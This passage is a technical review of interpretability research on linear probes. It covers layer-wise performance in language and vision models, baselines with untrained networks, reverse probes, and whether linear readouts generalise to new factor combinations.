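In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used features from every layer of several language models for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent. The best layer was often near the middle. Comparing the best of many intermediate layers with a single last layer favours the intermediate ones somewhat, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 16 percent.

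They attribute the advantage to compression, which they measure with an entropy. For the token vectors of one prompt, let p_i be the share of their total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. The entropy is

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy is zero if all the vectors lie along one line, and log 8 if they spread evenly over eight directions. In Pythia, which predicts the next token, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. Skean and colleagues argue that next-token prediction causes the middle layers to discard noise while keeping the important information. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of an image transformer that predicts the next patch of an image, but rose steadily up to the last layer in four image transformers trained in other ways.

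The paper's results fit this explanation only in part. BERT, which fills in missing words and processes the whole text at once, showed little compression, yet its intermediate layers also outperformed its last one. One of the four image transformers was a masked autoencoder, so its last encoder layer is an intermediate layer of the full network trained on the task.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the drop in entropy to a single token. In the middle layers, the vector for the marker that opens every text grows enormously, often to thousands of times its earlier length. They proved that the main direction's share is at least M/(M + R), where M is that vector's squared length and R is the total squared length of the other vectors. If one vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, that share is at least 99.99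 percent, however varied the others are. When the researchers removed the step that lengthens the vector in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

The enormous vector is nearly the same for every text, so including it in an average over tokens adds little more than a constant, which a linear readout can absorb. Low entropy of this kind should therefore make almost no difference to a linear probe, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think that compression helps probes.

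Their comparison of two readouts on the same multiple-choice science questions is more informative. They trained linear probes at each layer and also applied the model's own output weights to each layer. The probes were most accurate between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the model, then got worse. With the output weights, accuracy in the larger models barely changed until about halfway, then rose steeply towards the end. A probe can use the answer in any linear form, but the output weights work only if it is in the form of next-token scores. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes two competing pressures, first to build a full description of the text and then to turn it into a prediction. As models improve at prediction, the layers that do best at each of these get further apart.

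*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts, using the same benchmark as Skean and colleagues. Performance on classification and retrieval peaked in the last few layers, not the middle, though not always in the very last layer. It dipped 40 to 60 percent of the way through, where the entropy was lowest. The paper also tested whether a sentence lay closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. In most of the models, this became more reliable only in the later layers.

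The sag also appeared in a model whose entropy stayed roughly constant, so compression doesn't fully explain it either. Rizwan et al. and Skean et al. agree that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about the middle layers, possibly because they studied different models.

None of this explains why middle layers should be linear. Yang and colleagues' theory covers hidden layers, but in their deep linear networks α can only rise or fall steadily from the input to the last layer, so it can't peak in the middle. Nanda and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the layer before it, so a property with its own direction is easy for any later neuron to use.

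## What a successful linear probe shows

Most of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from linear probes. If a probe predicts a factor accurately on new examples, some weighted sum of the layer's features must track that factor. The probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence that the network has organised its features around the factor, which researchers often conclude. Probes can also succeed on networks that never learned anything about the factor.

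### Random features

A linear readout can do well on untrained features. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht fitted a linear readout to features of the form √2 cos(ω·x + b), where x is the input and the weights ω and the shift b are random. On Adult, a benchmark with 32,000 examples, a readout of 500 such features had a test error of 14.9 percent after nine seconds of training. A support vector machine, a standard nonlinear classifier, took seven minutes and had an error of 15.1 percent.

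Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a short proof of why this works. Suppose that a factor z(x) equals an average over all possible random features ψ_ω(x), each multiplied by a suitable weight β(ω). Now draw d of the features at random and average only those:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ_i β(ω_i) ψ_{ω_i}(x)

This is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear readout can compute it. The sum gets closer to the full average as the number of sampled features, d, grows. If no feature exceeds K in absolute value, and the average of β(ω)² is B, the expected squared error is at most K²B/d. For the cosine features, K² = 2, so if B is 5, the expected squared error with a thousand features is at most 0.01.

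A factor that changes abruptly with the input either has a large B or can't be written as such an average, so the argument covers only fairly smooth factors. On Forest Cover, another benchmark, even 5,000 cosine features gave an error of 11.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for a support vector machine.

Cover's formula implies that random features can separate a small set of examples however they are labeled, but such a readout may fail on new examples. Here the readout also works on new inputs, so testing the probe on new examples doesn't rule out random features as the explanation. The hidden layers of an untrained network are also random features, which helps explain why Alain and Bengio's probes improved with depth even before training. Experiments are needed to determine how wide a layer has to be for a given factor.

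### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "ran" might be tagged as a proper noun wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. This also works on new sentences, because most of their words occur in the training sentences.

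They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe and features | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but they also memorise a great deal. Hewitt and Liang reduced the linear probe's accuracy on random tags to 64.0 percent by limiting its weight matrix to rank 10, which lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points.

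The table also shows why small differences between layers are hard to interpret. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate, but probes on the second are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the features genuinely encode the property. The last row of the table casts doubt on this, because a layer with random weights still had a selectivity of 20.6, although its input was ELMo's trained word vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble the real one. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it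 always has the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorization.

### Untrained networks

A more direct check is to run the same probe on the same network before training. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this with LSTMs in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using probes with one hidden layer. An untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model at tagging parts of speech, and within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags.

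The gap widened when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes fewer labels. With 1 percent of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most common tag, while the best model lost only 2 points on parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words. Consistent with this, they found that nearby words could be identified better from the untrained network's features than from any trained network's. The number of labels a probe needs can therefore distinguish trained from untrained features when accuracy with plentiful labels does not.

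Probes in other fields have also done about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used a probe to read how drug-like each molecule was from a network that designs molecules. The probe scored 0.586 after the network was trained and 0.581 before. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a probe on the language model Qwen3-4B detected faults in industrial machines with an accuracy of 0.83. A probe on an untrained copy of the model reached 0.84, and one on the raw sensor signal reached 0.83.

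Sometimes the input already contains the factor in linear form. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) probed networks for remainders, such as what is left after dividing a number by 16. If the number is written in base 8, with last digit d₀ and second-to-last digit d₁, the remainder is

d₀ + 8·(d₁ mod 2)

because every earlier digit contributes a multiple of 64. Given one indicator for each possible value of each digit, a weighted sum of the indicators yields the remainder exactly, with no network at all. The paper therefore asks for two baselines, an untrained network and the bare input. Some properties did pass both. The leading digit of the result, which depends on several input digits together, was easier to read from the trained network.

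### Networks trained to memorise

Alain and Bengio avoided networks that had memorised random labels because they expected probe measurements on them to be "entirely meaningless". Later researchers probed such networks to see what information could still be read from them when the training labels had no pattern.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained an image network on photographs of textures, once with the correct labels and once with every label randomised. Linear regression recovered the amount of green, blue or yellow in a picture about equally well from both networks. It recovered orange, red and some measures of texture much better from the network trained with correct labels. Graziani and colleagues suggest that colour helps a network tell pictures apart even when it is only memorising them. If so, colour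 would be useful to the network without being part of any general rule.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the true classes in networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled labels. Their probe fits a subspace to each class and picks the one closest in angle to a new example. In the best case for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe was more than twice as accurate on new images as the network itself, though both were fitted to the same corrupted labels. Several standard probes, including logistic regression, did about as well. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that when training on random labels also includes randomly altered copies of each image, the true classes are readable through most of the network and the random labels only near its end.

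A linear probe can fit meaningless labels even when the network was trained on correct ones. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) assigned a random label to every training image in ImageNet and trained a linear layer to predict it from a vision transformer's features. The random labels had no effect on the transformer, which learned only the real classes. By the end of training, the linear layer got about 70 percent of the random labels right. It failed on untrained features and on those from the first block. Training had made individual images easier to tell apart, which is enough for a linear layer to fit random labels.

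A test on new images would expose this readout, because nobody can predict a random label for an image that was never given one. A probe that has memorized Hewitt and Liang's random tags is harder to catch because the same words reappear in the test data with the same tags.

### Reading a factor and using it

A network may not use a factor in its predictions even if training has made that factor readable. In *FactoryBench*, a probe could read whether a fault was present from the features of the Qwen3-4B model, but the model answered questions about this with an accuracy of 0.37, which is below chance.

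In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense would not vary and could not help with the task. A probe with one hidden layer could still distinguish past from present with 82.8 percent accuracy in one of the networks, compared with 82.9 percent after training on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on ordinary text. When the network started with random word vectors and was trained on the full mixed-tense dataset, accuracy was only 61.4 percent.

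To test whether a network uses a factor, researchers intervene on the features and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT. Suppose a linear probe for a property has weight vector w, scaled to length 1. Replacing h with

h − (w·h)w

deletes whatever the features hold along that direction. They trained a new probe on the result, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat the guess of the most common value. As a comparison, they deleted equally many random directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words from its last layer, which was 94 percent before any removal.

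| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the words it had to predict, a probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but removing this property did not make BERT's predictions worse. Removing part of speech, which a probe could read about as accurately, made them much worse. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing them meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. When the words were masked, removing information about phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent.

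The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove correlated properties too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two more precise ways of removing a property. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of three cases. This never happened with the newer methods.

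Researchers can also change a factor instead of removing it. To move a probe's reading from its current value φ(h) to a new value z′, one adds

(z′ − φ(h))·w / ‖w‖²

to the features, and checks whether the network now behaves as if the factor had changed. Nanda and colleagues' edits to the Othello board were a test of this kind. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes a useful step in between. One changes the input itself and sees whether the old probe still gives the right answer. If a red mug was the only target in the training data, a probe for the target's position might really report where the mug is, and a new target would reveal this.

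How much an intervention shows depends on the restrictions on how researchers choose what to change. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied swaps, in which a researcher copies the part of the features that supposedly holds a variable from one input to another. The swap succeeds if the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. When they allowed any invertible nonlinear map to pick out that part, they found maps that succeeded 100 percent of the time on language models with random weights. They also proved that under fairly weak assumptions such a map exists for any network and any algorithm. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the test can then miss a variable that the network uses in nonlinear form. Similarly, a linear probe can fail either because the variable is absent or because it is encoded nonlinearly. The survey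 by Lee and colleagues describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

### A stricter definition

Kutluozen and colleagues ask for more than a successful probe before saying that a network represents factors linearly. Let z̃ be the factors after a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. They say that a layer f implements a linear world model of these factors if

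f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where μ is a constant and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the factors and small. Specifically, its total variance must be at most σ² times the variance that the factors produce. If σ² is 0.25, the factors account for at least 80 percent of all the variation in the layer. The opposite case, which they call a kernel machine, is a rich set of features in which the factors happen to be readable but account for little of the variation.

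Their main test is a reverse probe, which predicts the features from the factors. Its reverse R² is the share of the features' variance that the factors explain. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the features, and its forward R² is the share of the factors' variance that the features explain. Suppose a layer has 102 features of equal variance, where two are the factors and the other 100 are uncorrelated with them. The forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 2/102, or about 0.02.

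With r independent factors, the reverse R² can't exceed the share of the layer's variance in its r leading principal directions, because a linear map from r factors can produce variation in only r directions. Dividing the reverse R² by this upper bound makes networks easier to compare.

Another test checks where in the layer's spectrum the factors lie. It takes the r leading principal directions, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each one that is linear in the factors. The third test trains a probe on images in one drawing style and applies it to images in another. Low scores rule out a linear world model, but the tests can't prove that a network has one, even when scores are high.

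A softmax layer does not need a high reverse R². If we multiply the two factor features in the example by ten, the reverse R² rises from 0.02 to 0.67, but a readout can make the same predictions by dividing two of its weights by ten. A feature's variance affects a readout mainly when training penalises large weights or uses few examples. The stricter definition therefore concerns how a network organises its features, and a network can fail it even when those features are sufficient for a linear readout.

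### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first ran the tests on a case where they knew the answer. They drew two factors uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 random cosine features, and fed the result to small ReLU networks. They trained some of these networks jointly with a linear readout to output the two factors, and left the others untrained.

The untrained network's forward R² was already close to 1 by a width of about 100, as expected from the random-features argument. At a width of 1,024, the trained networks had a forward R² of 1.000 with or without weight decay. The reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 in the untrained network. Two directions accounted for 99.6 percent of the layer's variance after training with weight decay, compared with 25 percent before training.

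The penalty on weights explains the difference. If a factor appears in the features at a small scale s, the readout needs a weight of 1/s to recover it, and weight decay penalizes large weights. The network can reduce this penalty by representing the factors at a larger scale. A forward probe does not reveal the difference between the two trained networks, because it recovers the factors perfectly from both.

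The other tests gave less clear results at large widths. The untrained network's spectral score rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024. Once the untrained network was wide enough, a probe trained on the centre of the square also worked fairly well at the edges.

### Two drawing styles

The experiment on a realistic network used DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer from Meta trained on unlabeled images. The inputs were generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and the probes targeted the twelve coordinates that give their positions. Each scene exists in two styles, underwater and Wild West, with 10,000 images in each style.

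On the network's summary vector of 768 features, the forward R² was 0.88, which usually counts as evidence of a linear representation, but the reverse R² was only 0.18. An untrained copy had a forward R² of 0.33, or 0.66 when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, and a reverse R² of 0.02. Training raised the reverse R² about ninefold but left it far from 1. In the underwater scenes, the ceiling was 0.61, and the trained network reached 35 percent of it and the untrained one 5 percent. Their spectral scores were 0.26 and 0.03, respectively.

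Kutluozen and colleagues ran the style test on the average of the network's patch vectors. Within one style, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions, which fell to 0.65 when they applied the probe to the other style. For the untrained network, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23. They regard this as their strongest evidence that training produced directions for position that don't depend on style.

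Correlation somewhat overstates how well the transferred probe works, because it ignores errors of scale. On the summary vector, even with its predictions rescaled using half of the images in the new style, the probe explained only 16 percent of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31 percent in the other. Training the network did not always improve transfer much. An untrained copy of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, transferred almost as well as the trained one, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34. An untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than a trained one.

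As an even simpler baseline, Kutluozen and colleagues ran the forward and reverse probes on the cartoons themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The forward R² was 0.995, higher than for any of the networks, and the reverse R² was 0.17, or 42 percent of its ceiling. DINOv3's summary vector did about as well as the pixels, with a similar reverse R² but a smaller share of its ceiling. The average of its patch vectors did better, with a reverse R² of 0.28, or 47 percent of its ceiling. They didn't report a style test on pixels, so the transfer result might still distinguish the network from the pixels.

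### When untrained networks score higher

On the synthetic benchmarks, forward and reverse probes often gave conflicting results about whether training had helped. The figures below are for DINOv3-B/16 with tuned penalties, and the trained network's figure comes first.

| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon scenes | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
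| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, training made the factors easier to read but reduced their share of the variance in the network's features. These images show a single object against a plain background, so its position, size and colour cause much of the variation in the pixels. An untrained network's features stay close to the pixels and effectively varied in two to four directions, so the network can get a high reverse R² without having learned anything. Dividing by the ceiling reverses the order of the trained and untrained networks for MPI3D but not for dSprites.

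The result can also depend on how the researcher codes the factors. Kutluozen and colleagues tried three codings, which differed, for example, in whether an angle was given as one number or as a sine and cosine. In two of six combinations of network and benchmark, the choice of coding changed whether the trained or the untrained network had the higher reverse R².

Results on photographs were closer to those on the cartoons. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, trained networks reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling and untrained ones 7 to 11 percent. Larger networks were no closer to a linear world model. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested on the cartoons, the forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

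A low score has several possible causes, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. Their reverse and spectral tests give low scores to a factor that the network encodes faithfully along a curve, and to one that has its own direction but little variance. A layer that uses superposition to store thousands of properties may give each a tiny share of the variance, in which case any short list of factors will score low. The same effect occurs on a small scale with the cartoons, where the people's skin colour and the direction they faced also varied from scene to scene. The twelve probed factors were all positions, so a network's reverse R² would have been lower if it had represented these other properties perfectly.

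## Whether linear readouts hold on new combinations and new data

Researchers usually test a probe on new examples with the same mix of factors as the training data, so the probe can pass by using anything that correlates with the factor in that mix. Testing on combinations of factors that never occurred in training is stricter because it breaks those correlations. Bernardi and colleagues' cross-condition test and Kutluozen and colleagues' transfer between drawing styles both do this.

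Such a test should be easy if each factor value adds a fixed vector to the features, whatever the values of the other factors. MPI3D's factors have 100 possible values in total, so 100 vectors would determine the features of all 1,036,800 combinations. A readout could then learn from a small share of the combinations and work on the rest.

### One missing pair

In an example with two colours, two shapes and two features, a red square lies at (0, 0). Changing red to green adds (1, 0), and changing the square to a circle adds (−0.8, 0.6). The green square is therefore at (1, 0), the red circle at (−0.8, 0.6) and the green circle at (0.2, 0.6). We train a colour readout on the red square, green square and red circle, and hold out the green circle.

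Gradient descent on the softmax loss, with no penalty on the weights, approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Here that boundary is the vertical line halfway between the red square and the green square, where the first feature equals 0.5. The green circle's first feature is 0.2, so the readout classifies it as red. A shape readout trained the same way classifies it as a square.

A correct linear readout of colour does exist. The sum x + (4/3)y equals 1 for both green shapes and 0 for both red ones. Training does not find it because other weights give a wider margin on the three examples. The four points form a parallelogram, so any linear readout f satisfies

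f(green circle) = f(green square) + f(red circle) − f(red square)

For the trained readout, which uses x alone, this gives 1 − 0.8 − 0 = 0.2. The red circle scores lower than the red square, so the green circle scores lower than the green square by the same amount. Least-squares regression with targets of 1 for green and 0 for red would get the missing pair right, since 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

The error in the example occurs because the angle between the two directions is 143 degrees. If the directions were perpendicular, both red shapes would get the same score, and the green circle would score as high as the green square. If the directions have equal length and the angle between them is between 60 and 120 degrees, the readouts classify the missing pair correctly, whichever pair it is.

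### Pretrained and disentangled image models

Real networks may not encode unfamiliar combinations as sums. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods to predict the factors of an image. They trained on about 30 percent of the images in dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D-Real and a set of generated faces.

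They divided each dataset in four ways. The first split was random and was the baseline. The second tested new combinations. In MPI3D, every training image had at least one of the robotic arm's two rotations in the lowest six of its 40 positions, and every test image had both in higher positions. The networks saw every position of each rotation during training, but never two high positions together. The third split tested values between those used in training, and the fourth tested values outside their range. The table shows the percentage of variance explained on MPI3D-Real, where a negative number means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

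| Model | Random split | New combinations | Values in between | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with independence penalty | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| SlowVAE, trained on pairs of similar images | 89.0 | −16.6 | −10.9 | −31.5 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

Pretraining helped ResNet-50 with unfamiliar values but not with unfamiliar combinations. The best of the 17 methods explained only 49 percent of the variance on new combinations. When a factor went beyond its training range, the models tended to predict a value inside the range, closer to the average than the true value was. If only one factor was outside its range, they still predicted the others fairly well.

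For the disentanglement methods, Schott and colleagues froze the features and trained a small nonlinear network to read the factors from them. Given the true factors as input, this readout explained more than 99 percent of the variance on every split, so the failure must lie largely in how the encoders represented the new images. Proofs that a method recovers the factors apply only to the distribution it was trained on, so an encoder can separate the factors on familiar combinations and mix them on others. Across datasets and splits, models with higher disentanglement scores tended to do better (a correlation of 0.63), but they still did worse overall than networks trained directly on the labels.

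The results on 3D Shapes were much better. Most methods explained over 97 percent of the variance on new combinations, and several reached 100 percent. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, wall and object stay in nearly the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, the network has to find the arm first.

These experiments do not test the linear readout on its own. The pretrained networks end in a linear layer, but Schott and colleagues retrained all their layers. Training only the last layer gave consistently worse results, so a linear readout evidently could not recover all the factors from the pretrained features.

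### When the directions must be perpendicular

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what the features must look like if a linear readout generalises. Their theorem covers k two-valued factors and a fixed encoder, with a separate linear classifier for each factor trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss (softmax loss with two classes). They consider many possible training sets, such as any one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single factor. After training on any of these sets, the classifiers must be right on all 2^k combinations. The classifiers must also give every input the same probabilities whichever set they were trained on, which Uselis and colleagues call stability.

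Under these conditions, the features of a combination c must be a sum with one vector for each factor,

z_c = Σ_i u_{i,c_i}

and the directions u_{i,1} − u_{i,0} of different factors must be perpendicular.

The proof uses the widest-margin boundary again. Each combination is the only example with its value of factor i in some training set, so it must lie exactly on the margin. By stability, all the training sets give the same weight vector w_i, so the score for factor i is 1 or −1 on every combination. Changing factor i therefore always moves the features by 2w_i/‖w_i‖², whatever the other factors are, so the features are a sum of contributions from each factor. Changing another factor j leaves the score for factor i unchanged, so w_i and w_j are perpendicular.

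Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that features of this form guarantee generalisation from these training sets. With two factors, this is the case of one missing pair.

The paper's title is stronger than the theorem, because correct answers on new combinations do not by themselves require perpendicular directions. In the colour and shape example, an angle of 70 degrees would be enough. But at any angle other than 90 degrees, the boundary depends on which pair is missing. With the original angle of 143 degrees, holding out the red square instead of the green circle moves the colour boundary from 0.5 to −0.3. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and show that without it, a linear readout can classify every combination correctly even when the features are far from additive.

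Linear readouts need at least k features to classify all combinations of k factors correctly, regardless of how the network is trained or how many values each factor has. With only two features, for example, the readouts for three two-valued factors correspond to three lines in a plane. These lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, but the factors have eight combinations.

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely pretrained image networks fit the theorem. They tested the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. The images came from dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, the last of which contains rendered animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and textures. They estimated each factor value's vector by averaging the features of all images with that value. Before scoring the fit, they kept only the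 directions that linear probes used to predict the factors, and rescaled the features so that a few large directions would not dominate the score.

Sums of these vectors explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance, compared with 12 to 42 percent in a network with random weights. The average absolute cosine (0 means perpendicular) between directions of different factors was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network. The directions are close to perpendicular, as the theorem requires, but the features are only partly sums of these vectors. Small cosines can still cause errors if the factors differ greatly in scale. With a cosine of −0.1, the widest-margin boundary misclassifies a missing pair when shape moves the features more than five times as far as colour.

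Networks whose features were closer to a sum also did better on unseen combinations. This is partly expected, because Uselis and colleagues used the same probes to measure accuracy and to find the directions for measuring the fit. Their test was also easier than Schott and colleagues'. Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on a random 10 percent of the combinations, which is 6,480 images in their reduced MPI3D. Each pair of arm positions appears in about 65 of those images, whereas Schott and colleagues removed most such pairs altogether.

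### Superposition and new combinations

A linear readout can fail even when features are exact sums, if the layer uses superposition, storing more factors than it has dimensions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that such a readout can be perfect on its training data but fail on new combinations of factors.

Three factors in two dimensions are enough for this to happen. Let their directions be

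w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

which are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. Two factors are active at a time, with strengths z between 0 and 1, and the layer holds the sum of their directions multiplied by their strengths. The task is to tell whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. As in one of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' illustrations, the training data contain factor 1 with factor 2, and factor 2 with factor 3, but never factor 1 with factor 3.

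The readout x + 0.58y responds to the three directions with 1, 0 and −1. When factors 1 and 2 are active, its value is z₁. When factors 2 and 3 are active, its value is −z₃, which is never above 0.5, as it should be when factor 1 is absent. The readout therefore classifies all the training data correctly. On the missing pair, factors 1 and 3, its value is z₁ − z₃, so strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.3, which is below 0.5 even though z₁ is above it. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, the readout detects only a quarter of the cases in which z₁ exceeds 0.5.

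No other linear readout can get all three pairs right, because the true boundary has a corner. A nonlinear method can, because every point in the plane lies between two of the three directions. Those two directions identify the active pair, and solving two equations then gives the strengths.

This is a small case of sparse coding, the remedy that Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose. For each input, it searches for the few active factors that best reproduce the layer's output y, by minimising

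½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here the columns of W are the factors' directions, h contains their estimated strengths, and the second term is the lasso penalty, as in Zhou and Klindt's simulation. A sparse autoencoder is faster because it has learned a fixed formula for estimating h, but that formula may work only for the combinations in its training data.

In simulations where one factor appeared with entirely new partners, sparse coding with the true directions was about 97 percent accurate at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 factors. The true directions are usually unknown, so the method must learn them too. With learned directions and up to 500 factors, it still reached 92 percent on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. With many more factors, it failed to learn the directions and was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders never had a consistent advantage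 over probing the layer directly. Using their learned directions in sparse coding's slower search did not help, because many of the directions were wrong.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a layer that stores a million properties, with 100 active at once, needs about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery, ignoring constant factors. Many language models have about 4,000 dimensions, which is between the two estimates. A linear readout can still work on most inputs in a layer of that size. If the directions are random, 100 active properties add noise of only about 0.16 in 4,096 dimensions, so failures should depend on which properties occur together.

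The evidence from language models is limited. On eight text classification tasks, sparse coding averaged 95.8 percent accuracy with features from Gemma-2-2B, and linear probes on the same layer averaged 95.6 percent. But the test texts resembled the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language, so nobody has shown that superposition causes linear readouts to fail on new combinations in language models.

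### Retraining only the last layer

Sometimes the features are adequate and only the readout needs to change. In the Waterbirds benchmark, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier learns to use the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) froze such a classifier's features and retrained its last layer on a small set of images balanced across combinations of bird type and background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination rose from about 75 to 93 percent.

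Suppose a linear readout classifies birds using two features that are independent given the class. One identifies the bird correctly 90 percent of the time, and the other records the background, which matches the bird in 95 percent of the training images. With each feature coded as 1 or −1, the best weights are log 9 (about 2.20) for the bird and log 19 (about 2.94) for the background. Because the background has the larger weight, the readout follows it whenever the two features disagree. The readout is therefore right on 95 percent of the training images but wrong on every bird with the unusual background. Training on balanced data reduces the background's weight to zero, and accuracy becomes 90 percent on both backgrounds.

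This is encouraging evidence about the features. It shows that the information was already linearly readable and that the original training data led the readout to rely on something else. But it is an easier test than leaving a pair out of training, because the new readout learns from the unusual combinations.

The later paper *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary training gives features about as good for last-layer retraining as those from methods designed to resist misleading cues. The choice of network and the pretraining mattered more, so last-layer retraining is still limited by the quality of the features.

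Keeping pretrained features frozen can also help when the new data differ from the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared a linear readout of frozen features with fine-tuning the whole network on ten datasets. Fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on data like the training data, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

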